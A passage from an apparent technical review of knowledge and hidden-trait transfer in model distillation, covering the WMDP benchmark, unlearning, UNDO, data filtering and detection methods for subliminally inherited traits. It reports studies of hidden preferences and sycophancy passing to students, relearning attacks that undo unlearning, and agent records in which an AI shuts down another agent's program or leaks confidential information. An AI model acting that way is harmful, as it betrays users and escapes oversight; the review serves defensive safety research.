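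| Nemotron-HQ-Synth (rephrased web text) | 18.33 | 10.04 |
| SYNTH (2025 synthetic corpus) | 10.87 | 6.07 |
| Cosmopedia (generator-driven) | 10.99 | 2.34 |

The Cosmopedia student scored more than a quarter lower than the web student on science, but more than four-fifths lower on TriviaQA. By contrast, Maini and colleagues found that students trained on Cosmopedia and on plain summaries of web pages had average scores within half a point of each other. All 14 of their tests are multiple choice, so the averages could easily hide a large difference in factual recall.

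Students trained on generator-driven corpora therefore seem to learn skills and common knowledge well but miss most of the teacher's less common facts. This is somewhat reassuring for a developer who wants to limit transfer, but only for facts that the generator seldom writes down. A student whose corpus included a thousand pages on leather tanning, for example, would probably learn a good deal about chromium, which is used in the process.

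### How often a corpus states a fact

A rough calculation shows when a corpus is likely to contain a particular fact. Let $N$ be the number of documents, $t$ the share on the relevant topic and $s$ the share of those that state the fact. The expected number of statements is

$$E = N \times t \times s$$

Suppose a developer generates 10 million documents spread evenly over 20,000 topics, or 500 per topic. If one in 50 documents on tanning mentions that chromium(VI) causes cancer, the student would train on about ten documents with this fact, or one in every million in the corpus.

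If each document is an independent draw, the chance that the fact never appears is about $e^{-E}$. With $E = 10$, that is about 1 in 22,000. A fact that appears in one document per 100 million has an $E$ of 0.1 and a 9.5% chance of appearing at all. But if the teacher knows 10,000 facts that are equally rare, the corpus will contain about 950 of them. So a developer can be fairly confident that a particular rare fact is absent, but not that all of them are.

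A student model won't necessarily remember a fact that appears in ten documents. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) reports that further training on a small set of documents was an ineffective way to teach a model their contents. Training on a larger and more varied corpus generated from the same documents worked better. Maini and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with invented biographies, in which rewriting the text also helped.

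Counting exposures alone can therefore mislead. Phi-4 trained on its synthetic text 13.8 times on average, so ten documents stating a fact would give it 138 exposures but only ten wordings. Yu and Xiong's student stopped gaining from exact repetition after a similar number of passes but continued to improve with new wordings. The number of exposures needed probably also depends on the student's size and what it has already learned, so no single threshold would make a corpus safe.

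### Choices that widen or narrow the transfer

The topic list has the most direct effect, because it sets $t$. Dropping tanning from the list removes 500 documents, but pages on industrial pollution or the history of leather may still mention chromium. The breadth of the prompt also matters, because a request for "everything a beginner should know about tanning" draws out more of the generator's knowledge than a request to explain one sentence.

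Long answers raise $s$, since a generator that has covered the obvious points will probably move on to less obvious ones. In grounded rephrasing, a length limit leaves little room for additions. Yu and Xiong's faithfulness reward required each rephrasing to be at most 1.25 times as long as its source. A developer could combine such a limit with an instruction to add nothing and a check of each output against the source.

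Sampling at a higher temperature makes rare statements more common. Suppose that at a temperature of 1, the generator continues a passage on tanning with a familiar remark 99% of the time and a rare fact 1% of the time. At a temperature of 2, the rare fact's share rises to about 9%. At 0.5, it falls to about 0.01%, so a fact expected to appear ten times in the corpus would be expected to appear only 0.1 times. Niklaus and colleagues found that repetitive text made worse training material, so lowering the temperature this far could also harm the student.

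Generators lose some rare material even without such measures. Yu and Xiong measured how predictable each document was to a model trained on ordinary web text, and found that an untrained generator's rephrasings lacked many of the unusual documents in the original collection. This loss is not selective, though, and a hazardous fact that is common in the generator's output would remain.

Grounded rephrasing takes its facts from source documents, but the generator can still add its own. *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining* (2025) describes one way to keep out a broader model's knowledge. The generator starts from a model trained on the student's own corpus and learns to write one document from a related one, so whatever it adds, it learned from text the student also reads. With this method, the developer gives up the help of a stronger teacher.

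The share of original text affects both the student's knowledge and the source of that knowledge. Compared with models trained on the final Phi-4 mixture, those trained on a mixture heavy in synthetic text scored 4.0 points higher on MATH and 3.0 lower on TriviaQA, while those trained on a combination of synthetic and filtered web text scored 0.7 lower on MATH and 6.9 higher on TriviaQA. Adding web text therefore improves recall, but the added facts come from the web pages, not the teacher. A control student has to be trained on the same web text, or a developer may mistake those facts for leakage from the teacher.

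Researchers disagree about what share of synthetic text is best for the student's overall performance. Kang and colleagues found that about 30% rephrased text worked best, while textbook-style text often worked best below 5% in their smaller runs. Niklaus and colleagues got their highest scores with 60% to 80% synthetic text. Differences in method may explain much of this gap. Kang's team mixed synthetic text with unfiltered web text and measured how well students predicted human writing, while Niklaus's team mixed it with carefully chosen web pages and tested students on benchmark questions.

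The pairing of generator and student also matters. *Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From* (2026) reports that neither the generator's ability nor the general quality of its text explained which corpora helped a given student. Text from related models seemed to work better, possibly because it strengthens abilities that the student already has. Hidden preferences also pass most easily between related models through text unrelated to those preferences, so a developer who picks a closely related generator to get a better student may also increase the transfer of hidden preferences.

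## Hazardous knowledge and suppression before distillation

Developers can limit how much of a teacher's knowledge reaches the student's training text by carefully choosing topics, lengths and temperatures, but the teacher still has that knowledge. A developer worried about a few dangerous subjects could first try to remove the teacher's knowledge of them through unlearning, which is training that removes or suppresses a chosen capability in an existing model. Unlearning often hides knowledge without erasing it, and whether a student inherits the hidden knowledge depends heavily on the student's starting weights.

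### The WMDP benchmark

Researchers need a test of hazardous knowledge that they can publish without helping anyone misuse that knowledge. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) presents one for biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. The first version has 4,157 questions with four options each, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one.

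The test is a proxy because it leaves out the most dangerous information. Its questions cover knowledge that leads up to that information, is closely related to it or is one part of it. A model that answers them well probably knows more of the dangerous material too.

Guessing also affects the scores. If a model knows the answers to a share $k$ of the questions and guesses the rest, its expected score is

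$$s = k + \frac{1-k}{4}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad k = \frac{s - 0.25}{0.75}$$

A score of 50% then corresponds to knowing a third of the answers, and a score of 40% to knowing a fifth, so a model that fell from 50% to 40% would have lost two-fifths of what it knew. Real models can also rule out implausible options without knowing the subject. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) used two alternative sets of the biology questions to reduce such shortcuts.

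Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge needed to help with an attack, but that a model with a high score may still be unable to combine its knowledge into a working plan. The first claim is weaker for a model that has just been through unlearning because, like the students trained on maths solutions, it may have stopped giving answers it could still produce. Researchers therefore use a relearning test, in which they briefly train the model on the removed subject and measure how fast its score recovers.

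### Two students with the same outputs

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) used relearning tests to compare students that gave the same answers but had different starting weights. They used harmless subjects in place of hazardous ones. In one experiment, a 100-million-parameter model learned English and Korean, and the researchers treated Korean as the knowledge to remove. In the other, a 300-million-parameter model learned the four operations of arithmetic, and they treated multiplication and division as the knowledge to remove.

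Each experiment also included an oracle, a model of the same design trained without any data on the unwanted subject. Its outputs are what a perfect unlearning method would produce. Two students then learned to match the oracle's probabilities on both the wanted and unwanted subjects. One started as a copy of the model trained on both subjects, and the other started from random weights. Both matched the oracle very closely.

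The researchers then trained both students and the oracle on the unwanted subject for 500 steps. They tried ten learning rates and reported the fastest recovery at each point. The student that started as the knowledgeable model relearned the subject quickly, while the student that started from random weights took about as long as the oracle.

A model with two weights shows how this can happen. Its answer to a multiplication question is $uv$, where $u$ stands for what its inner layers have learned about multiplication and $v$ for how strongly those layers affect the output. In this invented example, the correct answer is 3 and the oracle's is 0.

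The knowledgeable model starts with $u = 3$ and $v = 1$. Training it in small steps to answer 0 lowers $v$ to 0 but $u$ only to 2.83, because gradient descent on a product leaves $u^2 - v^2$ almost unchanged. The fresh student has $u = 0.1$ and $v = 0$, so it also answers 0. Both models are then trained on the correct answer with a learning rate of 0.1.

| Student | $u$ before relearning | Answer before relearning | After 1 step | After 15 steps |
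|---|---|---|---|---|
| Started with the knowledge | 2.83 | 0 | 2.40 | 3.00 |
| Started fresh | 0.1 | 0 | 0.003 | 2.39 |

The first relearning step changes the answer in proportion to $u^2$, which is 800 times as large in the first student. Matching the oracle only required the product to be zero, and the easiest way to do that was to disconnect the knowledge from the output. In real networks, knowledge that no longer affects the answers can remain in many more places. A developer who compared only the two students' outputs would have no reason to prefer one to the other.

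### Suppression followed by distillation

Developers rarely have an oracle, so Lee and colleagues replaced it with a teacher that had been through ordinary unlearning. They tried three methods:

- Gradient difference raises the model's loss on the unwanted subject while lowering it on the wanted one.
- Maximum entropy pushes the model's probabilities on the unwanted subject towards equal values for every token.
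- Representation misdirection pushes the model's internal activations on the unwanted subject in a random direction.

In the language experiment, the maximum-entropy method raised the loss on Korean from 3.47 to 12.38, close to the 12.45 that a model would get by giving equal probability to each of about 256,000 tokens. The loss on English rose only from 4.94 to 4.99. By this measure the model had forgotten Korean completely, but it relearned the language quickly.

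The researchers then distilled each suppressed teacher into a randomly initialised student of the same size, using forward KL on the original mixture of wanted and unwanted text. The students relearned the unwanted subject much more slowly than their teachers did, and in some cases almost as slowly as a model that had never seen it. Whatever Korean remained in the teacher's weights had little effect on its outputs, so the student received little of it. The shared-initialisation theorem gives no reason to expect hidden transfer here, because these students did not start from their teachers' weights.

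This worked less well when the unlearning itself was poor, because a fresh student also learns the flaws in the suppression. Before unlearning, the arithmetic model got about 87% of questions right, both on addition and subtraction and on multiplication and division. Maximum entropy left it with 80% and 1.3%, respectively. Representation misdirection left it with 62% and 6.8%, and the student of this teacher was less resistant to relearning.

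The method needs far fewer labels than filtering a whole training corpus. Less than 0.01% of the original training data had to be marked as wanted or unwanted, and the text for distillation needed no labels.

### UNDO

Training a student from random weights is expensive, so Lee and colleagues looked for a compromise between random weights and the teacher's own. Their method, UNDO (Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs), damages a copy of the suppressed teacher and then repairs it by distillation. The student's starting weights are

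$$\theta_{\text{start}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{suppressed}} + \alpha\beta N$$

Here $\theta_{\text{suppressed}}$ is the teacher's weights after unlearning, $N$ is random noise of the kind used to initialise a new network, $\alpha$ sets how much of the teacher's weights to replace, and $\beta$ scales the noise. With $\alpha = 0$ the student starts as an exact copy of the teacher. With $\alpha$ and $\beta$ both at 1, it starts from random weights.

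Suppose one of the teacher's weights is 2 and the noise drawn for it is 0.5. With $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the new weight is $0.4 \times 2 + 0.6 \times 0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.83$. The researchers used these settings in their main comparison. Most of the damage at these settings comes from shrinking the weights. They found that $\alpha$ had much more influence than $\beta$ on both the protection and its downsides.

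They measured the protection with a ratio similar to the gap recovered. It is 0 if the finished student relearns as easily as the suppressed teacher and 1 if it resists relearning as well as a model trained on perfectly filtered data. For Korean, the ratio rose roughly in line with $\alpha$, and even an $\alpha$ of 0.2 gave some protection. For multiplication and division, the improvement was meaningful only when $\alpha$ was at least 0.55.

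In the language and arithmetic experiments, UNDO at its strongest settings matched the resistance of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, while using 60–80% of the compute that retraining took. This figure compares numbers of training steps, so it doesn't seem to include the compute used to run the teacher during distillation. It also assumes that the developer already has a trained teacher. Most developers who distil do, so the comparison is fair for them.

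### The test on hazardous knowledge

Lee and colleagues also applied UNDO to Google's general-purpose model Gemma-2-2B and tested it on the biology and cybersecurity parts of WMDP. After unlearning, they set $\alpha$ to 0.25 and $\beta$ to 0, which shrinks every weight by a quarter, and repaired the model with 300 million tokens of general text. They then tried seven kinds of relearning. UNDO slowed relearning in both subjects, whichever unlearning method they had used.

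On average, the repaired model scored 4.88 points lower on MMLU than the original model, which scored about 55%. Guessing gives 25%, so the drop is roughly a sixth of the original model's advantage over guessing. More severe damage was much harder to repair.

| $\alpha$ | MMLU after repair |
|---|---|
| 0 (original model) | 55% |
| 0.25 | 49% |
| 0.35 | 37% |
| 0.6 | 25% |

UNDO did not have the clear lead it had in the language and arithmetic experiments, since some other unlearning methods offered a similar balance between general knowledge and resistance to relearning. The researchers attribute this to too little training. They used 300 million tokens, which is 0.015% of what Google had used for the original model. Repairs at an $\alpha$ of 0.6 had taken about 35% of the training text in the language experiment and 20% in arithmetic. A large developer could afford a longer repair, but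 nobody has shown how much better the result would be.

The drop in MMLU score may matter less to a developer of narrow students, since Ghita and colleagues' headline classifiers needed very little general knowledge. Such a developer could choose a high $\alpha$, or random weights, and repair the student only on the narrow task. Lee and colleagues did not test this. Their students were general models, the same size as their teachers and trained on broad text.

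Many narrow students also start from weights that this method does not cover. A student pruned from a suppressed teacher may keep knowledge hidden in the teacher's remaining layers, although pruning might give some of the protection that UNDO's noise gives. A student that starts as an ordinary open model has hazardous knowledge of its own, which suppressing the teacher's knowledge does not remove.

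### Filtering the teacher's training data

A teacher that never learns a subject has no knowledge of it to suppress. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with biology by training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of filtered data. Their filter first flagged documents containing at least two terms from a technical list, about 8.4% of the main training corpus. A small classifier could then check the flagged documents and restore those it classified as harmless. The filtering took less than 1% of the compute used for training.

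The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every document the list flagged. Those documents must have included a lot of harmless biology, yet the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. The filtered models did poorly on the biology part of WMDP and resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of related text, more than ten times what the best safeguards added after training could withstand.

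The result can't be compared directly with Lee and colleagues' 500 steps, because the models, subjects and amounts of text per step differed. But it is the strongest evidence so far that removing a subject early has a lasting effect. Removing it early also protects students made by pruning the teacher, while it is unclear whether suppression does.

Filtering can also be made more precise by removing individual tokens instead of whole documents. Rathi and Radford (2026) tested this in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, using medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject. Token filtering reduced medical ability as much as document filtering did but preserved more harmless knowledge. The effect grew with model size. For the largest model, they report a 7,000-fold compute slowdown in medicine, meaning it was roughly as good at medicine as an unfiltered model trained with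 7,000 times less compute.

However, filtering was ineffective for gpt-oss, an open model from OpenAI, according to a study cited in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026). Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering seems to work for whole fields of science or engineering, but not for simple tendencies such as toxic language or for very specialised scientific topics. Developers seldom say how much data they removed, which makes it hard to find out why only some filters worked.

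Casper and colleagues also report that outside testers have usually undone unlearning within several hundred training steps, and often within a few dozen. Even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, though it is unclear how hard it would be for an attacker to obtain suitable training text. A model that resists relearning takes more work to misuse, which may or may not be enough to stop anyone.

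O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still answer hazardous questions when the prompt contained a text with the relevant information. Filtering had not removed the models' general ability to read a technical passage and draw conclusions from it. A different safeguard, added after training, helped against this, but no combination of safeguards they tried withstood both further training and supplied text.

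### General skill supports hazardous skill

Hacking shows this overlap most clearly, because finding a flaw in a program takes much the same skills as writing and repairing programs. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, a very large model whose weights it planned to publish. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), Moonshot removed cyber-related data from the training corpus and from the reinforcement learning tasks, but kept general programming.

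Moonshot also tested a version trained without these cuts, which few developers do. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports the results of the company's own test of the ability to exploit real software flaws.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 (the previous model) | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |

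The cuts lowered the score by 9.5 points, or about a sixth of the 57-point rise from K3 to the uncut version. General skill could account for most of such a rise, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose an attack takes ten ordinary programming steps and two that need security knowledge, and fails if any step fails. If the model gets each ordinary step right 90% of the time and always gets the security steps right, it succeeds in $0.9^{10}$, or 35%, of its attempts. If its success rate on each ordinary step rises to 99%, it succeeds in 90% of attempts. If removing security data then lowers its success rate on each security step from 100% to 95%, it still succeeds in 82% of attempts. These numbers are invented to resemble Moonshot's, and other combinations would also fit.

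The result is less discouraging for data filtering than it first appears. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the new model is built on the same base as K3 and differs mainly in its later training. Moonshot traced the growth in hacking ability to security material in the mid-training data and security tasks in reinforcement learning, and removed both. The base presumably kept whatever it had already learned about security. O'Brien and colleagues, by contrast, started their models from random weights and filtered the data throughout training. Casper and colleagues list offensive and defensive security among the cases where nobody yet knows how well filtering can separate harmful abilities from useful ones.

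The same overlap affects distillation. A January 2026 study found that a frontier model's harmless answers in a scientific field can raise hazardous capability in open models trained on them. In a milder example of such transfer, Huan and colleagues' student gained 13 points in science from training on maths solutions. Suppressing a teacher's knowledge of dangerous topics would not prevent this transfer, because the teacher would still be good at the surrounding science.

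### Filtering the teacher's outputs

A developer can remove hazardous material from a teacher's outputs without changing the teacher. Kimi K3 may be an accidental example. The US government's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has accused Moonshot of training it on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable model. Anthropic blocks advanced requests about cyberattacks, so those outputs would contain little of that material. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests this could explain why K3 did well on general tests but poorly at exploiting software flaws. NIST, the US standards agency, found that K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, which tests that skill.

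This explanation is a guess, since there is no otherwise identical model trained on unblocked outputs to compare with K3. K3 still beat the open model that was best at cyberattacks in June 2026. If the missing outputs did hold K3 back, the protection did not last, because K3.1's score on Moonshot's test shows how much additional training could add.

*Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (Dixit, 2026) reports a more controlled test of output filtering. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote about 1,000 records of an AI agent doing office and computing tasks. Some of the agent's actions were harmful, such as shutting down another agent's program. Dixit trained separate copies of Llama 3.3 70B on these records, on the same records with the harmful actions removed, and on records that were harmless from the start. A fourth model was trained on ToolACE, a public collection of tool-use examples. The table gives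 the share of trials in which each model leaked confidential information in a test scenario.

| Training data | Leaking rate |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 4.6% |
| ToolACE | 7.3% |
| Harmless from the start | 15.5% |
| Harmful actions removed | 24.6% |
| Harmful actions included | 24.9% |

Removing the harmful actions made no measurable difference, so something in the rest of the record must have carried the tendency. In other cases, too, a trait survived when a teacher's text was filtered. However, all the leaking rates come from a single scenario and might change if it were worded differently.

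Dixit also tested the models on WMDP, where their scores rose. The controls suggest that this was not because hazardous knowledge had passed from Gemini to Llama. Scores rose by similar amounts in nearly all the trained models, including the one trained on ToolACE, which did not come from Gemini. The model trained on harmful actions differed from the rest, and Dixit has no explanation for the difference.

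The test was also small, with 100 samples, and Dixit shows the changes only in a graph. For a score near 50%, 100 questions give a standard error of 5 points, so by Wang's rule a difference would have to reach about 10 points to be convincing. Llama already had some knowledge of WMDP's subjects before this training, and fine-tuning may just have made it more likely to answer. MMLU scores did not fall, so the models had not become worse at multiple-choice questions in general. The WMDP results are therefore weak evidence on whether agent records can pass on a teacher's hazardous knowledge.

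### Narrower prompts and missing measurements

The last option is to prompt the teacher only on the student's task. A teacher that sorts headlines will rarely write about pathogens. This is probably the easiest protection to apply, and it may also be the most effective against the transfer of stated facts. But unrelated text can still strengthen a weak skill, as in the letter-counting experiment, and narrowing the prompts to medicine reduced but did not eliminate the transfer of a preference for cats.

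| Measure | Best evidence for it | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering the teacher's training data | 6.9-billion-parameter models resisted 10,000 steps of relearning | General skill, and the ability to use hazardous text in a prompt |
| Suppressing the teacher, then training a fresh student | Students of small teachers relearned almost as slowly as models trained on filtered data | General skill, and any knowledge in a student that does not start from random weights |
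| Filtering the teacher's outputs | Removes dangerous facts that the teacher writes out | Tendencies, as in Dixit's experiment, and general skill |
| Narrowing the prompts | Weaker transfer of a preference; no test with hazardous knowledge | Skills that pass through unrelated text |

These measures work at different stages, so a developer can combine them. Filtering the training data protects every later student, but the developer has to do it before training the teacher. Suppression suits a developer who already has a general teacher and can train students from random weights. For a student built from an existing model, the choice of that model may matter more than anything done to the teacher. An open model trained on filtered data would be a better starting point than a pruned copy of a teacher that knows the subject.

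None of these studies measured hazardous knowledge in a narrow student. Lee et al. and O'Brien et al. tested general models, Moonshot's comparison involved one of the largest open models, and Dixit's students were general models with a little extra training. Ghita et al. trained narrow students but tested them on MMLU, not WMDP.

The missing experiment would not be especially difficult to run. Researchers could take a general teacher and a suppressed copy of it, have both explain the same 200,000 headlines, and train two students on each set of explanations, one from random weights and one pruned from the teacher that wrote them. They would test all four students on WMDP before and after the same amount of relearning. A developer could check a finished student the same way. If the students trained from random weights relearned equally slowly with either teacher, narrow prompts would be enough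 protection for that task without suppressing the teacher. If only the pruned students relearned quickly, the danger would come from their starting weights and not from the explanations.

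## Detecting what a student has inherited

A developer can look for inherited traits in the training data, in the student's weights or in its answers. Checking the data before training gives the developer a chance to discard it. Researchers have tested most detection methods only on simple preferences, such as a liking for owls, so there is little evidence that these methods would detect inherited knowledge of chemistry.

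| Method | When it can first run | What the developer needs | Must the developer name a suspect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content filter | Before training | The text | Yes |
| Likelihood comparison | Before training | The text, and probabilities from the teacher and its base model | No |
| Gradient test | Before training | The text and the base model's weights | Yes |
| First-update test | Before training | The transfer set, and the weights of the teacher and the base model | No |
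| Text optimisation | Before training | The text and the base model's weights | No |
| Comparison of weight updates | After several trial students | The base model and several datasets from one teacher | No |
| Weight lens | After training | The base model and the student's weight update | No, only a list of candidate words |
| Word scan | After training | The student's probabilities and several trait-free students | No |

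### Screening the training data

A content filter can catch facts that the teacher writes out, but it can miss a trait that reaches the student through other words. In *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, Madl (2026) trained students to match teachers' probabilities while leaving chosen words out of the loss. In one test, the omitted words came from a public profanity list, yet five of them became 1,000 to 100,000 times as probable in the students as they had been before. In another, the teachers favoured particular brand names, and students gave those names an average probability of 40% on neutral prompts, although the names were never training targets.

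This happens because a model's output layer computes each token's logit from a separate row of weights, and related words have similar rows. A student that learns to raise the logits of "eight" and "nine" therefore also raises the logit of "seven". When Madl also left out the 100 tokens most similar to the hidden word, the word's probability fell from 49% to 3%. The effect was much weaker when students trained on number sequences.

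Asking a language model to read the data doesn't help much either. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* showed GPT-5.4-mini some number sequences from teachers that favored a particular animal and asked it to propose prompts that would explain them. None of its 20 final prompts named the animal.

A likelihood comparison can detect differences that no reader would notice. For each token $y_t$ in the data, the developer compares its probability under the teacher with its probability under the base model, then averages over all $n$ tokens:

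$$\text{gap} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_t \big(\log p_{\text{teacher}}(y_t) - \log p_{\text{base}}(y_t)\big)$$

Over enough data, the gap is positive if the teacher wrote the text and negative if the base model did. In the number-sequence experiment, the average loss was 0.410 under the teacher's animal prompt and 0.516 under the default prompt. The gap of 0.106 means a typical token was about 11% more probable under the animal prompt. But a teacher that had only learned a new writing style would also produce a positive gap. The comparison shows that the teacher's differences from the base model affect the text, but it doesn't identify those differences or show whether the student will learn them.

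The gradient test checks for a particular trait. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* computes how the original model's internal activations would have to change to fit the data better, averages this over many examples, and compares the result with steering vectors for known animals. In Gemma 2B, the average gradient pointed noticeably towards the right animal when the teacher's preference came from a steering vector. The match was weaker in Llama 3.1 8B, and the test failed in both models when the preference came from a system prompt. The paper gives no false-alarm or miss rate, and the researchers doubt that they could have identified the animals without already having the right vectors.

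### Predicting transfer from the first update

Madl's test before training builds on the shared-initialisation theorem, which says that a student's first step can't point away from its teacher. Madl measured how closely the step points towards the teacher, using the cosine of the angle between the student's first update $\Delta$ and the teacher's own weight change $d$:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{d^\top \Delta}{\|d\|\,\|\Delta\|}$$

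In the earlier example with three weights, $d$ was (0.2, 0.1, 0) and $\Delta$ was (0.02, 0, 0.04), which gives a coverage of 0.40. Coverage is usually much smaller in real networks because they have many more weights.

The test worked very well for digit classifiers trained on noise. Across 54 kinds of noise image, coverage separated the students that learned digits from those that didn't with an AUC of 0.997, where 0.5 is guessing. At a threshold with 20% false alarms, it missed none of the transfers. For images of fine-grained noise, coverage predicted 81.5% accuracy on digits and the student reached 82.5%, although Madl had expected little transfer.

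Results varied among language models. For teachers trained to favour a single word, the AUC was 0.94 in Pythia-1B but 0.49 in a small Qwen model, where the test missed 70% of the transfers at the same false-alarm rate. Even the Pythia result is less useful than it looks, because when Madl gave the student a different base model, coverage dropped but the preference passed just as strongly. A developer who relied on the low score would have wrongly cleared that student.

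Madl attributes the transfer of these word preferences to similarities between rows of the output layer, which are much the same in separately trained models. Coverage, however, only measures agreement that depends on the starting weights. Tang and colleagues, by contrast with Madl, found that a preference almost stopped passing between two Pythia models when they left the animal names out of the loss. The strength of the teacher's preference may explain the difference, since Madl trained teachers directly to give one word a high probability.

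### Comparing updates from several datasets

The method in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, called STIFLE, needs no suspect. It assumes that a teacher's hidden trait changes every student in much the same way, whatever the task, while useful skills change some students more than others. The procedure has five steps:

1. The teacher writes several datasets, each for a different task.
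2. The developer fine-tunes a fresh copy of the base model on each dataset and subtracts the base model's weights, which leaves one weight update per dataset.
3. The developer averages the updates and measures how much they vary in each direction.
4. Dividing the average by the variance gives a direction in which the updates agree unusually well.
5. The developer changes a model strongly along that direction and reads its answers to find out what the direction means.

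Suppose that a model has only two weights, one for a hidden trait and one for a skill, and that four datasets produce these invented updates:

| | Trait weight | Skill weight |
|---|---|---|
| Number lists | 0.9 | 2 |
| Colour names | 1.1 | 2 |
| Maths solutions | 0.9 | 6 |
| News summaries | 1.1 | 6 |
| Average | 1.0 | 4 |
| Variance | 0.01 | 4 |
| Average divided by variance | 100 | 1 |

The average update points mostly towards the skill because the skill's weight changes more. After the division, the direction is almost entirely the trait. In a real network, nobody knows which weights hold the trait, and it may be spread over many of them. STIFLE therefore collects the variances and covariances in a matrix $S$ and computes the direction from the average update $\bar{\Delta}$:

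$$\hat{u} = \frac{S^{-1}\bar{\Delta}}{\|S^{-1}\bar{\Delta}\|}$$

To remove the trait from another student with update $\Delta$, the developer subtracts $\alpha$ times the part of the update that lies along $\hat{u}$:

$$\Delta_{\text{edited}} = \Delta - \alpha\,(\hat{u}^\top\Delta)\,\hat{u}$$

If the new student's update is (1, 5), setting $\alpha$ to 1 changes it to about (−0.05, 4.99), which nearly eliminates the trait and leaves the skill almost unchanged.

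The researchers tested STIFLE on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with ten datasets from teachers with preferences for particular animals. For each task, they computed the direction from the other nine datasets. Some value of $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 removed the preference without harming performance on the task. Values between about 5 and 8 damaged the model and made it mention the animal in answers to unrelated questions. A developer could read those answers to identify the trait.

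STIFLE always returns a direction, even if the teacher has no hidden trait, so the developer must judge whether the amplified answers reveal anything. The researchers tested it only with animal preferences, one base model and small LoRA updates, and its false-alarm rate is unknown. It would probably be less effective at finding hazardous knowledge. If the teacher's chemistry knowledge influenced its maths solutions more than its colour lists, its effect would vary between the updates, and the division would suppress it along with the useful skills.

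### Turning a hidden trait into a prompt

When a teacher's preference comes from a system prompt, no other prompt should make the teacher's data more probable. The text-optimisation method, SALVE, therefore searches for the prompt that makes the data most probable under the unmodified base model.

SALVE first trains a soft prompt, a list of 128 vectors that replaces words in the system prompt. It then asks the model to repeat its system prompt in plain language. Because the model often gives a generic answer, SALVE generates many candidate sentences, keeps those that best predict the data and extends them. In 18 of 20 runs on number sequences, the final prompt named the right animal. An earlier method that also asked the model to put its soft prompt into words succeeded in 7 runs, and seven methods of other kinds succeeded in none.

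SALVE also detected animal preferences in data that had barely changed an ordinary student. A positive result can therefore be correct about the data but a false alarm about the student. Llama students did acquire the preferences when the researchers added 16 random tokens or emojis to the system prompt in both training and testing. A developer who clears a dataset after one student learns nothing from it might therefore get a different result after a small change to the training.

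SALVE was much less reliable when the teacher's preference came from a steering vector. In about a third of those runs, its candidate prompts included one that named the animal, but it selected a different prompt. It did better on human-preference data that the researchers had filtered to encourage flattery or malice. For almost every student model, at least one run produced a prompt from which a separate language model could guess the trait. Prompts from randomly chosen data almost never led to a correct guess. Some prompts also contained invented material, such as criticism of carbohydrates in one that correctly described flattery.

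A single prompt can express a tendency more easily than a large body of knowledge. SALVE might detect that a teacher tends to talk about chemistry, but it probably can't recover hundreds of chemical facts.

### Reading the finished student

A student's weight update can reveal a trait that its answers don't show. The weight lens, from *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, computes a direction for each candidate word from the base model's representation of that word. It then measures how strongly the update writes to the model's internal activations along each direction, sums this over several layers, and ranks the words by the total.

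The researchers trained 30 students on number sequences from teachers with a preference for a particular animal or colour. The lens ranked the right word first among 12,688 English words for 24 students and in the top ten for all 30. Most of the near misses were close in meaning, such as "kitten" for "cat". Using the probabilities of the students' answers worked less well. When the researchers ranked 30 possible answers by how much their probability had risen, the right one came first for at most 17 students.

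The lens always ranks some word first, so the researchers also compared scores with those of ten students whose teacher had no special preference. The scores distinguished students with a trait from those without one, with an AUC of 0.998 to 1.000. A threshold that caught 90% of the students with a trait flagged none of the ten without one, but ten students are too few to measure a low false-alarm rate.

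Negative attitudes were harder to identify. For 19 students of teachers that hated an animal or colour, the lens mostly returned words such as "coward" and "stressful", and the hated animal or colour never reached the top ten. A modified lens, which removed the direction of each word it found before searching again, recovered it for 10 of the 19. Sampling the students' answers could also mislead. Students of the teacher that hated owls never named owls as their favourite animal, yet they gave that answer a higher probability than the base model did.

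Madl's word scan needs only the student's token probabilities. It compares each token's probability with its usual value in 30 trait-free students and flags the token with the largest increase. With about 50,000 tokens, some probabilities will rise by chance, so Madl set the threshold using the largest increase in each trait-free student. The scan had an AUC of 0.999 and raised false alarms in 6.7% of trait-free students.

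The scan was much less useful for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's false claims. The student acquired 63% of the teacher's sycophancy even though words of agreement and correction were left out of the loss. The scan flagged the student as unusual, but no single word accounted for the behaviour, and editing the flagged words did not remove it. A hazardous skill is probably more like sycophancy than like a favourite word, because it depends on the question and affects many words at once. Finding such a skill therefore requires testing what the student can do.

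### Ability hidden by a narrow output format

A student that has learned to write only headline labels may answer a chemistry question with "Merger". Suppose that the correct option is B and that the student gives these invented probabilities to its next token:

| Next token | Probability |
|---|---|
| Start of a headline label | 97.0% |
| A | 0.4% |
| B | 1.9% |
| C | 0.4% |
| D | 0.3% |

A student allowed to write freely will almost always give a label and score close to zero, but if the developer compares only the four letters, B ranks well above the others. Mansurov and colleagues scored their benchmark students the second way, so a student could receive credit without producing a valid answer.

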